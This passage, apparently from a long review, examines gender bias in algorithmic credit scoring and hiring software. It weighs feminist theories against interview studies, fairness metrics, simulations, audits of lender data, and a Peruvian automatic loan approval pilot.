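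The same problem can hide real discrimination. A hypothetical lender demands a 95% chance of repayment from women but only 90% from men. Half the women who apply have a 95% chance and half have 92%, while four in five men have a 98% chance and the rest have 90%. The lender plainly discriminates by refusing the women at 92% and accepting the men at 90%. Yet the women it approves repay 95% of the time and the men 96.4%, so someone looking only at averages might think it had been generous to women.

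The lenders' account is also puzzling. They said that women repay better and that their models can learn gender, so a model trained to predict repayment should have given women higher scores. Smith argues that formal employment may matter for a mortgage but be a poor guide to whether someone can repay a small loan. If so, a model trained on small loans should have given it little weight. Perhaps the models predicted lifetime value instead of repayment, or lenders set loan sizes by income whatever the score. Or perhaps the scoring did not disadvantage women at all, and the gap came from phones and applications. The interviews don't provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

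Some of the firms could probably test whether their models treat women unfairly, because they made small loans at random, including to people whom their later models would refuse. If women whom the model would refuse repaid those loans more often than men whom it would only just accept, the model is turning away better risks because of how it treats women. The firm would need to know each borrower's gender, and the test would cover only people who had applied and only very small loans, but it would still be far better evidence than anyone's recollection of averages.

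### What borrowers in Kenya reported

Smith's thesis adds the borrowers' side. In April 2024 she surveyed 342 users of one lender's app in Kenya, 47% of them women. She also analysed 234,740 Google Play reviews of the app. The lender, which she agreed not to name, sent the survey invitations, and about 3% of those invited responded. More than half of the respondents had a university degree, compared with 3.5% of Kenyans.

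| Outcome | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Had paid late | 37.7% | 45.6% |
| Had defaulted | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Had received no loan offer | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Average loan | $117 | $141 |

The differences run in the direction the interviewees described, but none is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The survey was small, so this does not show that women and men are the same. Reliably detecting a gap in defaults this small would take roughly 1,100 women and 1,100 men. The survey therefore gives only weak support to Dante's claim that women repay better "full stop".

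The loan sizes are a little more informative. Users of this app do not request an amount; the lender decides how much each person may borrow, so it is less likely that women got smaller loans simply because they asked for less. But more of the men had borrowed ten times or more, so if the lender raised limits for repeat customers, men would have got larger loans for that reason alone.

The survey also suggests that some gendered features may help women. Women had fewer loan apps than men, 2.6 on average against 3.2, and were more likely to use only this one. People who used only this app were less likely to pay late or default, and once Smith allowed for this and other characteristics, gender made no significant difference to either outcome. In this group, a model that penalises people for having many finance apps would tend to help women. Features that measure willingness to repay may favour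 women, while those that measure ability to repay may favour men, and an outsider cannot tell which have more effect.

Of the 22 rural women in the survey, five (23%) had received no loan offer, compared with 6% of all respondents. Yet rural women's record of late payment and default was not significantly different from other people's. One would expect this pattern if the model misjudged them, and a comparison of all women with all men would not have shown it. But the finding rests on five people, and when Smith allowed separately for being a woman and for living in the countryside, the combination of the two was no longer significant.

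Users generally thought the loans had helped them. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change, they rated the effect on their hopefulness about the future at 4.4 and the effect on their ability to make financial decisions nearly as high. Self-employed women reported larger benefits than others. The respondents had got into the app and answered a paid survey about it, so they may be more satisfied than most. They were also better connected to banks than other Kenyans. Among the women, 36% had taken a formal loan, against 19% nationally. Even so, 43% of the women and 34% of the men said they'd had no other way to get the money they needed.

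### How much do the two frameworks contribute?

In the paper on the interviews, Smith gives technofeminism a supporting role, and it adds little to what she takes from Haraway because she draws much the same lesson from both. She uses situated knowledge to interpret the lenders' beliefs and default discrimination to interpret the results. The effect of technology on gender relations appears mainly in the warning about self-fulfilling prophecies.

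Sarah, one of the interviewees, said that if a Kenyan household has two handsets, the better one goes to the man at its head. An app that runs only on smartphones therefore reaches him first, before any model has scored anybody. One East African fintech had begun to offer credit scoring on basic phones, partly to reach more women. Cockburn and Ormrod would have studied how those phones were used at home, including who applied for loans, who held the money and whether anything changed between husband and wife.

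Situated knowledge explains the lenders' beliefs less well than it first seems to. Sarah, a woman in East Africa, and Chris, a man in Europe, praised the machine's lack of bias in nearly the same words, so gender and location evidently did not determine their views. Smith's explanation is plausible: they share an industry whose ideas come from American banking and Silicon Valley. To test it, she would have needed to interview lenders outside that industry, such as the managers of savings cooperatives, to see whether they thought differently.

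Smith holds herself to Haraway's demand for accountability. In the thesis, she describes herself as a white American-Canadian woman who lives near Silicon Valley and held a fellowship on gender and AI at the US government's aid agency during the interviews. She thought some interviewees gave her a corporate script, and one man laughed when she asked about fairness and called it a "US kind of question". She says she expected from the start to find that the way these tools are built and managed reinforces gender inequality. Readers can allow for that expectation when they weigh her interpretation, but they cannot check the interpretation against the lenders' records, which she never received.

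## What have feminist studies of hiring software found?

Most feminist researchers who study hiring have had no better access to the software than Smith had to the lenders' models, and have worked from interviews, marketing material and published accounts. Three researchers who did not use feminist theory got the closest view of hiring software in use, by spending seven months inside an employer.

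### From the advertisement to the shortlist

Kelan (2025) explains in *Patterns of Inclusion* that hiring should begin with a job analysis, in which specialists list the knowledge, skills and abilities the job requires. Later stages should measure applicants against that list. Employers often buy the software for these stages from several vendors.

| Stage | What the software does | How gender can affect the result |
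|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Suggests wording and chooses who sees the advert | Some wording attracts more men, and people who never see an advert cannot apply |
| First contact | A chatbot asks whether applicants meet basic requirements | A requirement such as late shifts may rule out more women than men |
| Résumé screening | Searches for keywords or computes a score | Career breaks, clubs and colleges can act as proxies |
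| Tests | Scores games and personality questionnaires | The "right" profile may come from existing staff |
| Recorded interview | Records answers to set questions, which software or trained staff then score | Women and men may describe the same skill in different words |
| Ranking | Combines the scores and applies a cut-off | A small difference in scores can decide who reaches a recruiter |

Résumés usually go into an applicant tracking system, a database that recruiters can search. Kelan cites figures that 98% of Fortune 500 companies use one and that screening with these systems removes about three-quarters of candidates. To get past the screening, some applicants have typed "Oxford" or "Cambridge" in white text, which a recruiter cannot see but a keyword search will find.

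Software seldom makes the final hiring decision. One of Kelan's interviewees described her company's process as a "mass rejection system". The company gets far more applications than it has jobs, so software removes the applicants who fit the profile least, and staff choose from the rest without ever meeting those removed.

### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a tool for ranking résumés. Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down applicants for technical jobs who had gone to a women's college or mentioned something like being captain of a "women's chess club". These phrases worked as proxies for gender, so the tool could disadvantage women without being given applicants' gender.

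The shortage of women in the data may not be the whole explanation, though people usually blame it. Kelan writes that the résumés belonged to existing employees, while Yarger, Payton and Neupane (2019), in *Algorithmic Equity in the Hiring of Underrepresented IT Job Candidates*, write that people had submitted them. This difference can affect whether a model penalises the word "women's". Suppose that 900 men and 100 women apply to a company, which hires a tenth of each, and that a fifth of the women's résumés in each group, hired and rejected, contain the word. It will then appear on 2% of the résumés in both groups, so a model that compares them won't learn to penalise it. But a tool that scores applicants by their likeness to the 100 people hired will treat the word as unusual, since only two of their résumés contain it.

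If Amazon's engineers compared successful applicants with unsuccessful ones, the penalty suggests that recruiters had been turning women down more often. If they scored applicants on their similarity to existing staff, the shortage of women on staff could have caused the penalty without any prejudice among recruiters. Kelan adds that outsiders do not know whether Amazon did a job analysis or checked that the scores predicted performance. It is also unclear from these accounts how many women the tool ranked too low, or whether any lost a job because of it. The case shows that a model can penalise women without a column for gender, but not how often hiring tools do so.

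### The ideal worker

The sociologist Joan Acker argued that employers build jobs around an "ideal worker", someone who is always available because somebody else takes care of home and children. The description sounds neutral but fits more men than women. Acker later used the term "inequality regimes" for the linked practices and beliefs that sustain inequality within an organisation. Her theory is related to technofeminism but explains organisations rather than machines.

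Kelan gives an example of how the ideal worker can get into a model's training data. Managers at a professional services firm rated their staff each year from 0 to 5. Company policy required a rating even for women on maternity leave, and many managers gave these women a 3 because they had not been at work. If ten women would each have earned a 5, but three were on leave and got a 3, the group's average falls to 4.4, although no manager thought less of their work. Kelan suggests that a model trained on such ratings might learn to rate women of around 30 as mediocre. A gender-blind model could learn a similar pattern from gaps in employment.

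An employer can reasonably care whether people will be at work, but these ratings were supposed to record how well they did their jobs. An engineer who checked the data for errors would find none, because the database would match what the managers entered. To find the problem, someone has to ask what managers meant by a 3 and whether that depended on whom they were rating.

*Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities* (Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 212 publications from computing, management, social science and law, and applies Acker's theory to hiring software. Acker thought that people question unequal practices once they can see them. Hughes and colleagues argue that software makes these practices harder to see and makes them seem legitimate from the start. They also object that researchers increasingly treat AI as a cure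 for individual recruiters' prejudices, and so neglect how the organisation works.

Like Smith's thesis, the review includes a statement of its authors' position. They are four social scientists who see inequality as a feature of social structures and knowledge as a product of power relations, so they were likely to find that computer scientists pay too little attention to those structures.

### Taking gender out of the application

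Yarger and colleagues looked for software that might help at a time when women held 24% of technical jobs in the United States, and African Americans and Latinos held 5%. They describe four products. Blendoor removed names, photographs and dates from résumés. GapJumpers tested applicants' skills anonymously before anyone read about their background. Interviewing.io let students practise technical interviews anonymously and then introduced the best performers to employers. Textio predicted how job advertisements would perform and suggested changes, such as replacing "rock star", which attracts more men, with "high performer".

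Yarger and colleagues assess these products through design justice, a feminist approach concerned with who gets to design a system and who benefits from it. They do not use Wajcman's or Haraway's theory. Design justice led them to consider how people reach an employer in the first place, which a study of biased scores would have missed. Interviewing.io said that 82% of its university candidates came from outside the elite universities, and a recruiter at a campus careers fair would never have met many of them. But the figure does not measure how many candidates got jobs. Yarger and colleagues acknowledge that they had no evidence on whether any of the products made the industry more diverse.

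Drage and Mackereth (2022) take a harsher view of software that removes gender in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*. They studied how Retorio, myInterview and HireVue, which sell software that assesses interviews, described their products. They searched the companies' white papers and the 1,275 pages of their websites for the words "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender", and analysed the passages they found. Retorio described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color". Drage and Mackereth also looked at Censia, whose software had an "anonymous mode" that let recruiters hide names and other personal details.

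Drage and Mackereth object that gender is a system of power, not a piece of information that someone can delete from an application. In their view, it affects the jobs a woman has held, how she talks about herself and how other people judge her manner. The writer bell hooks argued that insisting that everyone is the same tends to leave one group as the standard. Drage and Mackereth follow her in arguing that hiding applicants' gender does not change an employer's picture of a good candidate, who has historically been a white man.

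Whether anonymity helps depends on what caused the disadvantage. Suppose a recruiter deducts one mark for a woman's name and another for a two-year career break. If software hides the name, she will still deduct a mark for the break. Blendoor's designers also removed dates, which would hide the break. Designers can therefore act on an understanding of how gender affects careers, but removing dates also hides how much experience someone has.

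Drage and Mackereth's reading of Retorio is less convincing. The company said it compared average personality scores for men and women, which required knowing people's gender, and would adjust its data if it found a significant difference. So despite the talk of blindness, Retorio claimed to make the kind of comparison that hardly any of Smith's lenders described. A better objection is that equal averages do not show that the scores are right, since software that scored everybody at random would also pass the test.

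### Does the software produce the candidate it looks for?

Drage and Mackereth's most original claim is that hiring tools help to produce the "ideal candidate" they are supposed to identify. An employer first tells the vendor which traits its good employees have, and the software looks for words, expressions and gestures associated with those traits. Applicants try to work out what the software rewards, and some universities coach students for interviews that use such software. People who perform well get the jobs. If the vendor later uses them as examples of good employees, the next model will look for more people like them.

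This argument rests on the work of the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad and on Judith Butler's view, shared by Wajcman, that gender is something people keep doing. Drage and Mackereth apply Butler's idea to traits such as enthusiasm. In their theory, applicants may start to behave as the software expects, so that its predictions seem to improve although the employer has not found better workers. Asking only whether the software measures enthusiasm accurately could miss this effect.

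They also claim, more radically, that the traits do not exist independently of the tool that observes them. They support this with Barad's interpretation of experiments in quantum physics, in which the measuring apparatus affects what physicists observe. But results about tiny particles do not show that a webcam creates conscientiousness. Someone who has filed her tax return early every year for a decade was conscientious before any software assessed her. The social argument about what applicants learn to do is stronger without the appeal to physics.

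Journalists' tests of the products are more useful evidence. A Bavarian broadcaster had an actor record interviews for Retorio's software and found that glasses lowered the score for conscientiousness. A bookshelf in the background raised another test subject's score considerably. These results show a problem with the software even without feminist theory, but Haraway's question about whose eyes people are seeing with suggests an explanation. Retorio said its data represented people's "behaviors and perceptions". If its scores come partly from other people's impressions, the software may be predicting how conscientious an applicant looks to those people, some of whom associate books with diligence.

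Drage and Mackereth do not claim that the tests proved discrimination. They concede that they did not study how the software worked, and they chose the three companies partly because journalists had already criticised them. Marketing pages are good evidence of what vendors think employers want to hear, but they are poor evidence of what the engineers understood about gender and do not show who got hired. Drage and Mackereth also offer little proof that the whole cycle, from the employer's profile to the next set of training data, has happened anywhere.

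### Forty top performers

For *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman watched such a profile in use. They spent 726 hours observing the human resources (HR) department of a multinational they call MultiCo, where more than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 graduate trainee posts. In September 2018 MultiCo introduced software from a vendor that promised to remove bias. Applicants played games that measured traits such as assertiveness. To find out which traits mattered, HR had asked 40 employees with high appraisal scores to play the same games. The software then gave each applicant a percentage for how closely they matched these top performers.

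Forty people is a small sample for identifying what distinguishes top performers. The vendor claimed to assess over 150 skills and traits. If analysts compared the 40 with other employees on 150 traits at the usual 5% significance level, they could expect to find seven or eight significant differences by chance, even if the two groups did not really differ.

In a trial of the software, HR found that managers tended to choose extraverts, although the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR staff took this to confirm that the managers were biased. They may have been right, but appraisals had identified the top performers, and these normally come from managers too, so HR was largely checking one set of managers' judgements against another.

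People began to disagree about fairness once the scores affected whom they could hire. A sales manager wanted to keep an intern who had done well, but the intern scored 30%. The manager argued that human assessment should count for more than the games, while HR insisted on treating all applicants consistently. Yet HR staff varied the pass mark themselves, requiring at least 85% for a popular programme in Germany, but they had to accept lower scores for a less popular one in Britain. Other managers feared that the company was "cloning people".

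In spring 2019 the analysts reported that human assessors had rejected applicants with match scores of 92%. An HR manager asked whether the software worked, and the analytics team's manager asked whether the human assessors did. Neither could tell from those cases, because the rejected applicants never worked for the company.

Some applicants cheated. One opened a second account after getting a low score and did much better. Another explained that two people could beat a memory game by photographing the screen. This supports Drage and Mackereth's view that applicants adapt to the software, but also suggests that they may adapt only in how they take the test. These applicants learned to score well without becoming more like the top performers.

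Van den Broek and colleagues used theories of organisational justice, which deal with what people at work consider fair. They conclude that the software changed what people at MultiCo meant by fairness. Before it arrived, HR staff had mostly talked about suppressing personal bias. Afterwards they also had to weigh accuracy, consistency and the chance to correct mistakes. The study does not report how women and men fared, or how many of the 40 top performers were women. A feminist researcher would have asked about both, especially because an HR manager said the company wanted diversity of thought and "not just diversity like gender and nationality".

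The dispute over the intern also illustrates partial views. The sales manager had seen him work but had not seen the other applicants. HR could compare thousands of people, but only by their results in a few games.

In 2021 the same researchers published a longer study of developers who built a machine-learning system for hiring at a large international organisation. The developers had wanted to exclude hiring experts because they expected to learn from the data who would be a good employee. Over two years they found that they needed the experts, and working on the system made the experts reconsider how they judged people. Both groups ended up combining machine learning with expert judgement. The researchers call this mutual learning, and it resembles what Haraway hoped for when people join partial views, but it did not include the people being judged.

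Van den Broek (2022) wrote the thesis *Artificial Intelligence at Work* after three years with a vendor and its main client, and rejects the idea that AI has predictable effects on the organisations that adopt it. VU Amsterdam describes a case that illustrates this. Recruiters had no use for a complex algorithm that matched candidates to jobs, because it did not fit the way they worked, but a simpler tool that pointed out candidates they had overlooked was a success.

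### Bias as something to repair

Of these researchers, Kelan uses technofeminism most directly. She adopts Wajcman's view that gender and technology shape each other, and mentions situated knowledge briefly, to warn that women who see a flaw in a design may not have the power to change it. She interviewed people who design, sell and use hiring software, and tried some of the products. She wanted to know how people who believed software improves hiring dealt with the evidence that it can discriminate.

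Nearly all the interviewees treated bias as a fault they could repair. Anton said that software learns prejudice from people and is useful precisely because it exposes that prejudice. Kenneth recommended training data with equal numbers of women and men. Henry's company had found in its recorded interviews that women and men used different words for the same abilities, so it made its software ignore those words. Ginny would block both "rugby" and "childcare". Blocking these words stops the software from using them as proxies for gender, but it also discards what the applicant used them to say. A woman who describes settling a dispute between parents at a childcare cooperative may get less credit for it.

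The interviewees proposed repairs to the data, the human raters and the algorithm. Because Kelan expected the software to reflect the organisation around it, she also noticed how rarely anyone questioned the profile that applicants had to fit. If a company has always thought that salespeople should be extraverts, all these repairs can succeed and the software will still favour extraverts. Kelan suggests that occasionally hiring an unusual candidate might break such patterns. Alisha was the only interviewee to say that employers hide behind algorithms to "ignore difficult conversations" about inequality.

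However, Kelan goes too far when she writes that attempts to change these patterns will be futile without a thorough understanding of how society and technology shape each other. Her interviews do not show this. An engineer who finds that a model penalises the phrase "women's chess club" can remove the penalty without such an understanding, and some women will rank higher as a result. The interviewees may also have exaggerated how well their repairs worked, since many of them made or sold the software, and Kelan had no results to check their claims against.

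The interviewees' caution about hiring software often had more to do with publicity than with fairness. Kirsty's company turned down one vendor because its own experts could not explain how the model worked and were not convinced it was unbiased. Kirsty said the main concern was protecting the brand. Esme said her clients in the United States were worried about lawsuits. Yarrow, in *New Accelerants of Inequality Regimes*, used Acker's theory to study 21 developers and vendors of hiring software and describes apathy among them about gender equality. Smith heard something similar from lenders, many of whom did not think closing the gender gap was their job.

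### Language models in recruitment

Few studies have applied Wajcman's or Haraway's ideas to the language models that some employers now use to read résumés. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) lists Wajcman's *Feminism Confronts Technology* in its references. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, call for transparency and measures to reduce bias. But a researcher could recommend these without feminist theory, and citing Wajcman for the general point that technology is not neutral would not change what an experiment measures.

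The theory could be more useful for explaining why experiments disagree. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) found that several open-source models tended to recommend men for interview, especially for better-paid jobs. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) found that 22 leading models favoured candidates with women's names. Old prejudices absorbed from training text do not by themselves explain this difference, because they should make all the models favour men. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the experiments' models and methods. Developers also adjust their models after the initial training, possibly in different ways.

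Kelan describes one such adjustment. To stop ChatGPT from producing racist and sexist text, OpenAI needed people to label examples of it, work that companies often send to contractors in the Global South. Someone had to decide what counted as sexist, and the labellers had to apply that decision to thousands of passages. A technofeminist could follow those instructions from the developer's office to the labellers and on to a recruiter's shortlist, much as Cockburn and Ormrod followed the microwave oven. Haraway's questions would apply to the labels, since a worker in Nairobi and an engineer in San Francisco may disagree about whether a sentence is sexist, and the model's users will not see the disagreement.

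### "Human recruiters are biased too"

Vendors and employers have a good reply to much of this criticism, which is that human recruiters are biased too and software is easier to examine than a person's mind. Henry told Kelan about a study of ratings of candidates for jobs such as nursing and construction, in which the machine's scores were less biased than people's. Jasmine said that software makes hiring more consistent until managers get involved, for instance by picking only the men from a list of well-qualified people. Kelan cites supporting research in which using AI reduced diversity because managers did not follow its ranking.

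Hiring software is not always fairer than human recruiters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that on one recruitment platform, recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those the AI produced alone, and that the recruiters' lists were fairer still when they deliberated more. Human bias is therefore no reason to assume that a particular product is less biased.

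Vendors are right that software is easier to test than a recruiter. An auditor can give a model the same résumé a thousand times under a woman's name and a man's name, whereas a recruiter would soon notice. Several of Kelan's interviewees described regular checks. Lucy's company uses a second algorithm to test the first, and Kirsty's looks every year at how different groups fare. But swapping names on a résumé shows only the effect of the name, so that test would miss a rule that penalizes career breaks.

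A single software error can also lead many employers to reject the same applicant. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If ten recruiters judge her independently, the chance that all of them reject her is about one in a thousand. If all ten employers use the same model and the same profile, the chance is one in two.

Comparing software with a recruiter who relies on gut feeling also leaves out trained people who score interviews by written criteria. Ginny said that such people score about 80% of her company's recorded interviews. Their criteria are based on a job analysis, and the company found that this approach reduced human bias. If so, some of the improvement that vendors credit to AI may come from asking every applicant the same questions and judging the answers by the same criteria, which an employer can do without a model.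 To find out what the software adds, an employer would have to compare it with trained interviewers who work this way.

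## Do measured outcomes in lending and hiring agree with the two frameworks?

Records of decisions are needed to show how women and men fare, because interviews with the makers of these systems show only what the makers believe. Before collecting her data, Smith used feminist theory to make predictions that such records could contradict. She expected lending apps to reinforce existing inequality, because developers who treat men as the default would reward the ways men typically use money and phones. She also expected women who gained access to the apps to report larger benefits than men.

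Situated knowledge gives a looser prediction. If builders see people from a limited position, their systems should make more mistakes about the people whose circumstances the builders know least. These mistakes could hurt women, but they could also lead a lender to rate women too highly.

Economists had reached similar expectations without feminist theory. In *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance*, Morse and Pence (2020) argued that replacing human discretion with algorithms reduces discrimination from prejudice, but that complex, opaque algorithms can make statistical discrimination (judging people by the average of a group they resemble) easier. A finding that software disadvantages women is therefore not evidence for technofeminism in particular.

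### Measures of fairness that conflict

Common measures of whether a lender treats women worse than men can give opposite answers. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for loans of the same size, and 180 of the women and 150 of the men would repay. These shares, 90% and 75%, are the groups' base rates. The lender approves 150 women, of whom 144 repay, and 125 men, of whom 120 repay.

| Measure | What it compares | Women | Men |
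|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants approved | 75% | 62.5% |
| Equal opportunity | Share approved among those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive parity | Share who repay among those approved | 96% | 96% |
| Equal false positive rates | Share approved among those who would default | 30% | 10% |

The lender passes two of these tests and fails the other two. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) uses equal opportunity to study a micro-lending platform, on the grounds that qualified people should have the same chance of a loan whatever their gender. Someone who worries about debt might care more about the last row, because a woman who cannot repay may be worse off with the loan.

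A better model would not remove the conflict unless it made no mistakes about whom to approve. The false positive rate is the product of three numbers:

false positive rate = (share of repayers approved) × (defaults ÷ repayments among those approved) × (repayers ÷ defaulters among all applicants)

The false positive rate is 0.80 × 6/144 × 180/20 = 30% for women and 0.80 × 5/120 × 150/50 = 10% for men. The first two factors are the same for both groups because the lender satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity. The third depends only on the base rates, and is 9 for women and 3 for men. If the base rates differ and some approved borrowers default, a lender that satisfies both measures must have unequal false positive rates.

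Another measure, calibration, is how closely risk estimates match actual default rates. If a model estimates a 10% risk of default for each person in a group, about 10% of them should default. If 10% of the men with that estimate default but only 7% of the women do, the model overestimates the women's risk. This is close to what John, one of Smith's interviewees, meant by bias.

### Does leaving gender out protect women?

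Countries have different rules on whether lenders may collect and use an applicant's gender. American law bars lenders from doing either for most consumer loans other than mortgages. The European Union lets them collect it but not use it in individual decisions, and Singapore allows both. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, simulated how the same lender would behave under each set of rules. They trained models on public data from Home Credit, a global fintech. The data covered more than 300,000 borrowers, according to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*.

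In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, Ovchinnikov reports that barring lenders from using gender made discrimination about 2.8 times as great and cut profit by about 0.25%. In one simulation, letting the lender use gender cut women's rejection rate by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged.

The figure of 2.8 comes from comparing the shares of approved women and approved men who repay, which can differ even when a lender applies one accurate rule to everybody. As a multiple, it also does not show how big the original gap was. The fall in women's rejections is better evidence, because profit rose at the same time, which would be surprising if the extra women approved had been bad risks. But this was a simulation on past borrowers, so it cannot show how people whom lenders had turned away would have repaid.

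Part of the explanation is that most past borrowers are men. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. Among people with three years of work experience, 8% of women and 11.5% of men default. If 80% of the past borrowers with that much experience were men, a gender-blind model predicts a risk of 10.8% for all of them and refuses everybody. If the engineers rebalanced the data so that half the cases were women, the model would predict 9.75% and approve everybody, including the men, who still default 11.5% of the time. Kelley and colleagues found that rebalancing reduced discrimination but lowered accuracy and profit by varying amounts.

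Their results also bear on John's belief that a model with enough data doesn't need gender as an input because gender can be inferred from the other data. A second model could predict applicants' gender from their other features with up to 91% accuracy, yet leaving gender out still hurt women. Kelley and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure. Some features help predict default only in combination with gender, so when gender is missing, the procedure tends to drop them too.

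When the lender used the guessed gender instead of the real one, discrimination fell by almost 70% and profit rose by 0.15%. American lenders would find this hard to defend, since they are supposed to exclude both gender and proxies for it.

### An audit with the lender's own data

Simulations do not show whether real lenders make this mistake. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, a large American fintech gave Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) the records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including every feature its model used. Smith's interviewees never offered her such access. Software made every approval and pricing decision. The platform could not ask about gender, so it estimated each borrower's gender from their first name.

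Coots and colleagues compared the profit on loans to different groups, a test first proposed by the economist Gary Becker. Profit was a better guide than default rates because this lender charged riskier people more. If its risk estimates were right, it should have earned about the same return on every group. Comparing default rates would have run into the problem of the marginal borrower.

A simplified one-year loan shows why. The lender thinks a woman has a 5% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing, and charges her 15% interest. It expects to earn 0.95 × 1.15 − 1, or about 9.3%. If women like her default only 4% of the time, it earns an average of 10.4% on their loans. A lender that estimated the risk correctly and aimed for the same 9.3% return would have charged her 13.8%, so the extra profit is a sign that she paid too much.

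The platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. Its own return targets don't explain the gap, because they were higher for men, who were riskier. To test whether the gap arose because men were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers, Coots and colleagues estimated what would have happened if everyone had taken the first loan they asked for, and the gap remained.

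The remaining explanation was mistaken estimates of risk. The company withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a gender-blind model from the same features. Their model was well calibrated for men but slightly overestimated women's risk of default. The real loans showed the same pattern, with women defaulting less often than men who paid the same interest rate.

The problem was hard to see in overall accuracy. A standard measure is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repays. It was 66.5% for the blind model and 66.7% for one that also used gender and race. But the second model was calibrated for every group. Using it would have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and lowered men's by 0.5. Women's average interest rate would have barely changed, while men's would have risen by 0.3 percentage points, so much of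 the correction would have come from ending a discount for men.

Most of this fits what technofeminists expect of a gender-blind model, but the results for race do not. The platform earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The blind model underestimated Black borrowers' risk, so they paid less interest than their repayment record warranted. Correcting the model would have cut their approval rate by three points and raised their interest rate by 0.8 points.

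Coots and colleagues suggest that groups with the same income may differ in whether they have relatives who can help in a bad month. If that is the reason, the model favoured Black borrowers because its data left out a disadvantage they faced. Inequality outside the model would then have caused the error, as both frameworks would suggest, but in the opposite direction from what critics usually predict. The test also covers only people who got a loan, so a lender that unfairly refused Black applicants or women and then priced the remaining loans correctly would pass.

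Other evidence suggests that the error about women extends beyond one company. Gies College of Business (2025) reports research on American borrowers in which women's credit scores were 6 to 8 points too low. The scores also predicted default slightly less accurately for women than for men across most types of loan.

In Mexico, where lenders may legally use gender, researchers tested the remedy on data from RappiCard, a credit card linked to a delivery app. They trained separate models for women and men, rather than adding gender as a feature, so that every feature could carry a different weight for each group. According to Smith, the women's model approved 12.3% of the women whom a single model would have rejected, while only 4% lost out from the change. *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning* describes the loss of predictive accuracy as insubstantial, and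 USAID (2024) states that lenders could expand women's access to credit without harming loan performance.

### Charging what people will pay

A lender can overcharge women without misjudging their risk. Suppose 100 women and 100 men are each offered a $100 loan, and everyone who borrows repays. At 10% interest, they all accept. At 12%, 95 of the women accept but only 70 of the men, because more men look elsewhere. Raising the rate from 10% to 12% increases the lender's interest income from $1,000 to $1,140 on loans to women, but cuts it from $1,000 to $840 on loans to men. Software that maximises income and can infer gender from other features will charge most women more. An audit of calibration would not detect this, because the risk estimates are correct.

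The profit test would detect this, since the lender earns more on women. According to Coots and colleagues, American courts have held that only creditworthiness can justify such differences in price, and have rejected market forces as a justification. No court had yet applied this principle to prices set by an algorithm.

*Gender Discrimination In Online Peer-To-Peer Credit Lending* (2017), by Chen, Li and Lai, examined one of China's largest peer-to-peer platforms, where individuals lend to one another. Women were more likely than men to get funding, but they paid higher interest even though they defaulted less. Approval rates alone would have suggested that the platform favoured women.

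### The Apple Card complaint

The best-known accusation against a lending algorithm dates from 2019, when a husband and wife compared their Apple Cards. His credit limit was 20 times hers, although her credit record was better, and the company refused to raise hers. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that "we do not know your gender or marital status".

New York's financial regulator investigated the accusation, which had made headlines, by examining data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no violation of fair lending law, and that women and men with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. It did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

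INSEAD Knowledge attributes the outcome to the bank not using gender in its algorithms. That cannot be the whole reason, since the regulator also compared results. But Coots and colleagues point out a limit to this comparison. If a model never receives gender, women and men with identical features will get identical decisions, and an audit that adjusts for all the features will correctly find no effect of gender. The audit can't show whether those women would have repaid more often than those men. The regulator would have needed to track repayment to find that out.

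The regulator's explanation of the couples' complaints is also relevant to technofeminism. Some people who shared money with a spouse assumed they had the same credit profile, but a woman who uses her husband's card as an authorised user may have much less credit history of her own. The bank judged people individually, as the law expects, using records that reflected how couples had divided their accounts.

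### Replacing the loan officer

None of this shows whether an applicant would do better if a person made the decision. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) examines a pilot that a large Peruvian bank ran in 2012 and 2013. The 1,883 applicants owned small businesses, and about half were women. Each applicant answered questions about personality, intelligence and integrity on a tablet and received a score. Anyone above a threshold automatically got a loan offer, with the amount tied to the score. Everyone else went to a loan officer, who visited the business and had more freedom to set the amount.

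Arraiz and colleagues compared applicants just above and just below the threshold, who were similar except in how the bank judged them. Loan officers offered loans to about 80% of both women and men, so an audit of approval rates alone would have found no problem. But within six months, 48% of the men below the threshold had taken out a new loan, from this bank or another, and the figure for women was 18 percentage points lower. Women who borrowed got 61% less than men, or roughly $1,800 less on an average of $3,000.

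Above the threshold, Arraiz and colleagues found no significant gender gap in offers, borrowing or loan size. Automatic approval did not lead to more defaults, and women defaulted less than men on both sides of the threshold, so repayment rates did not justify the officers' caution about women.

This finding may not generalise. The bank was new to lending to small firms, and its officers, most of them men, had little experience of it. The researchers found no such gap when applicants borrowed elsewhere before the pilot. They also infer that women turned down loans because the offers were small, but the bank's records, which cover fewer loans, do not show a significant difference in size.

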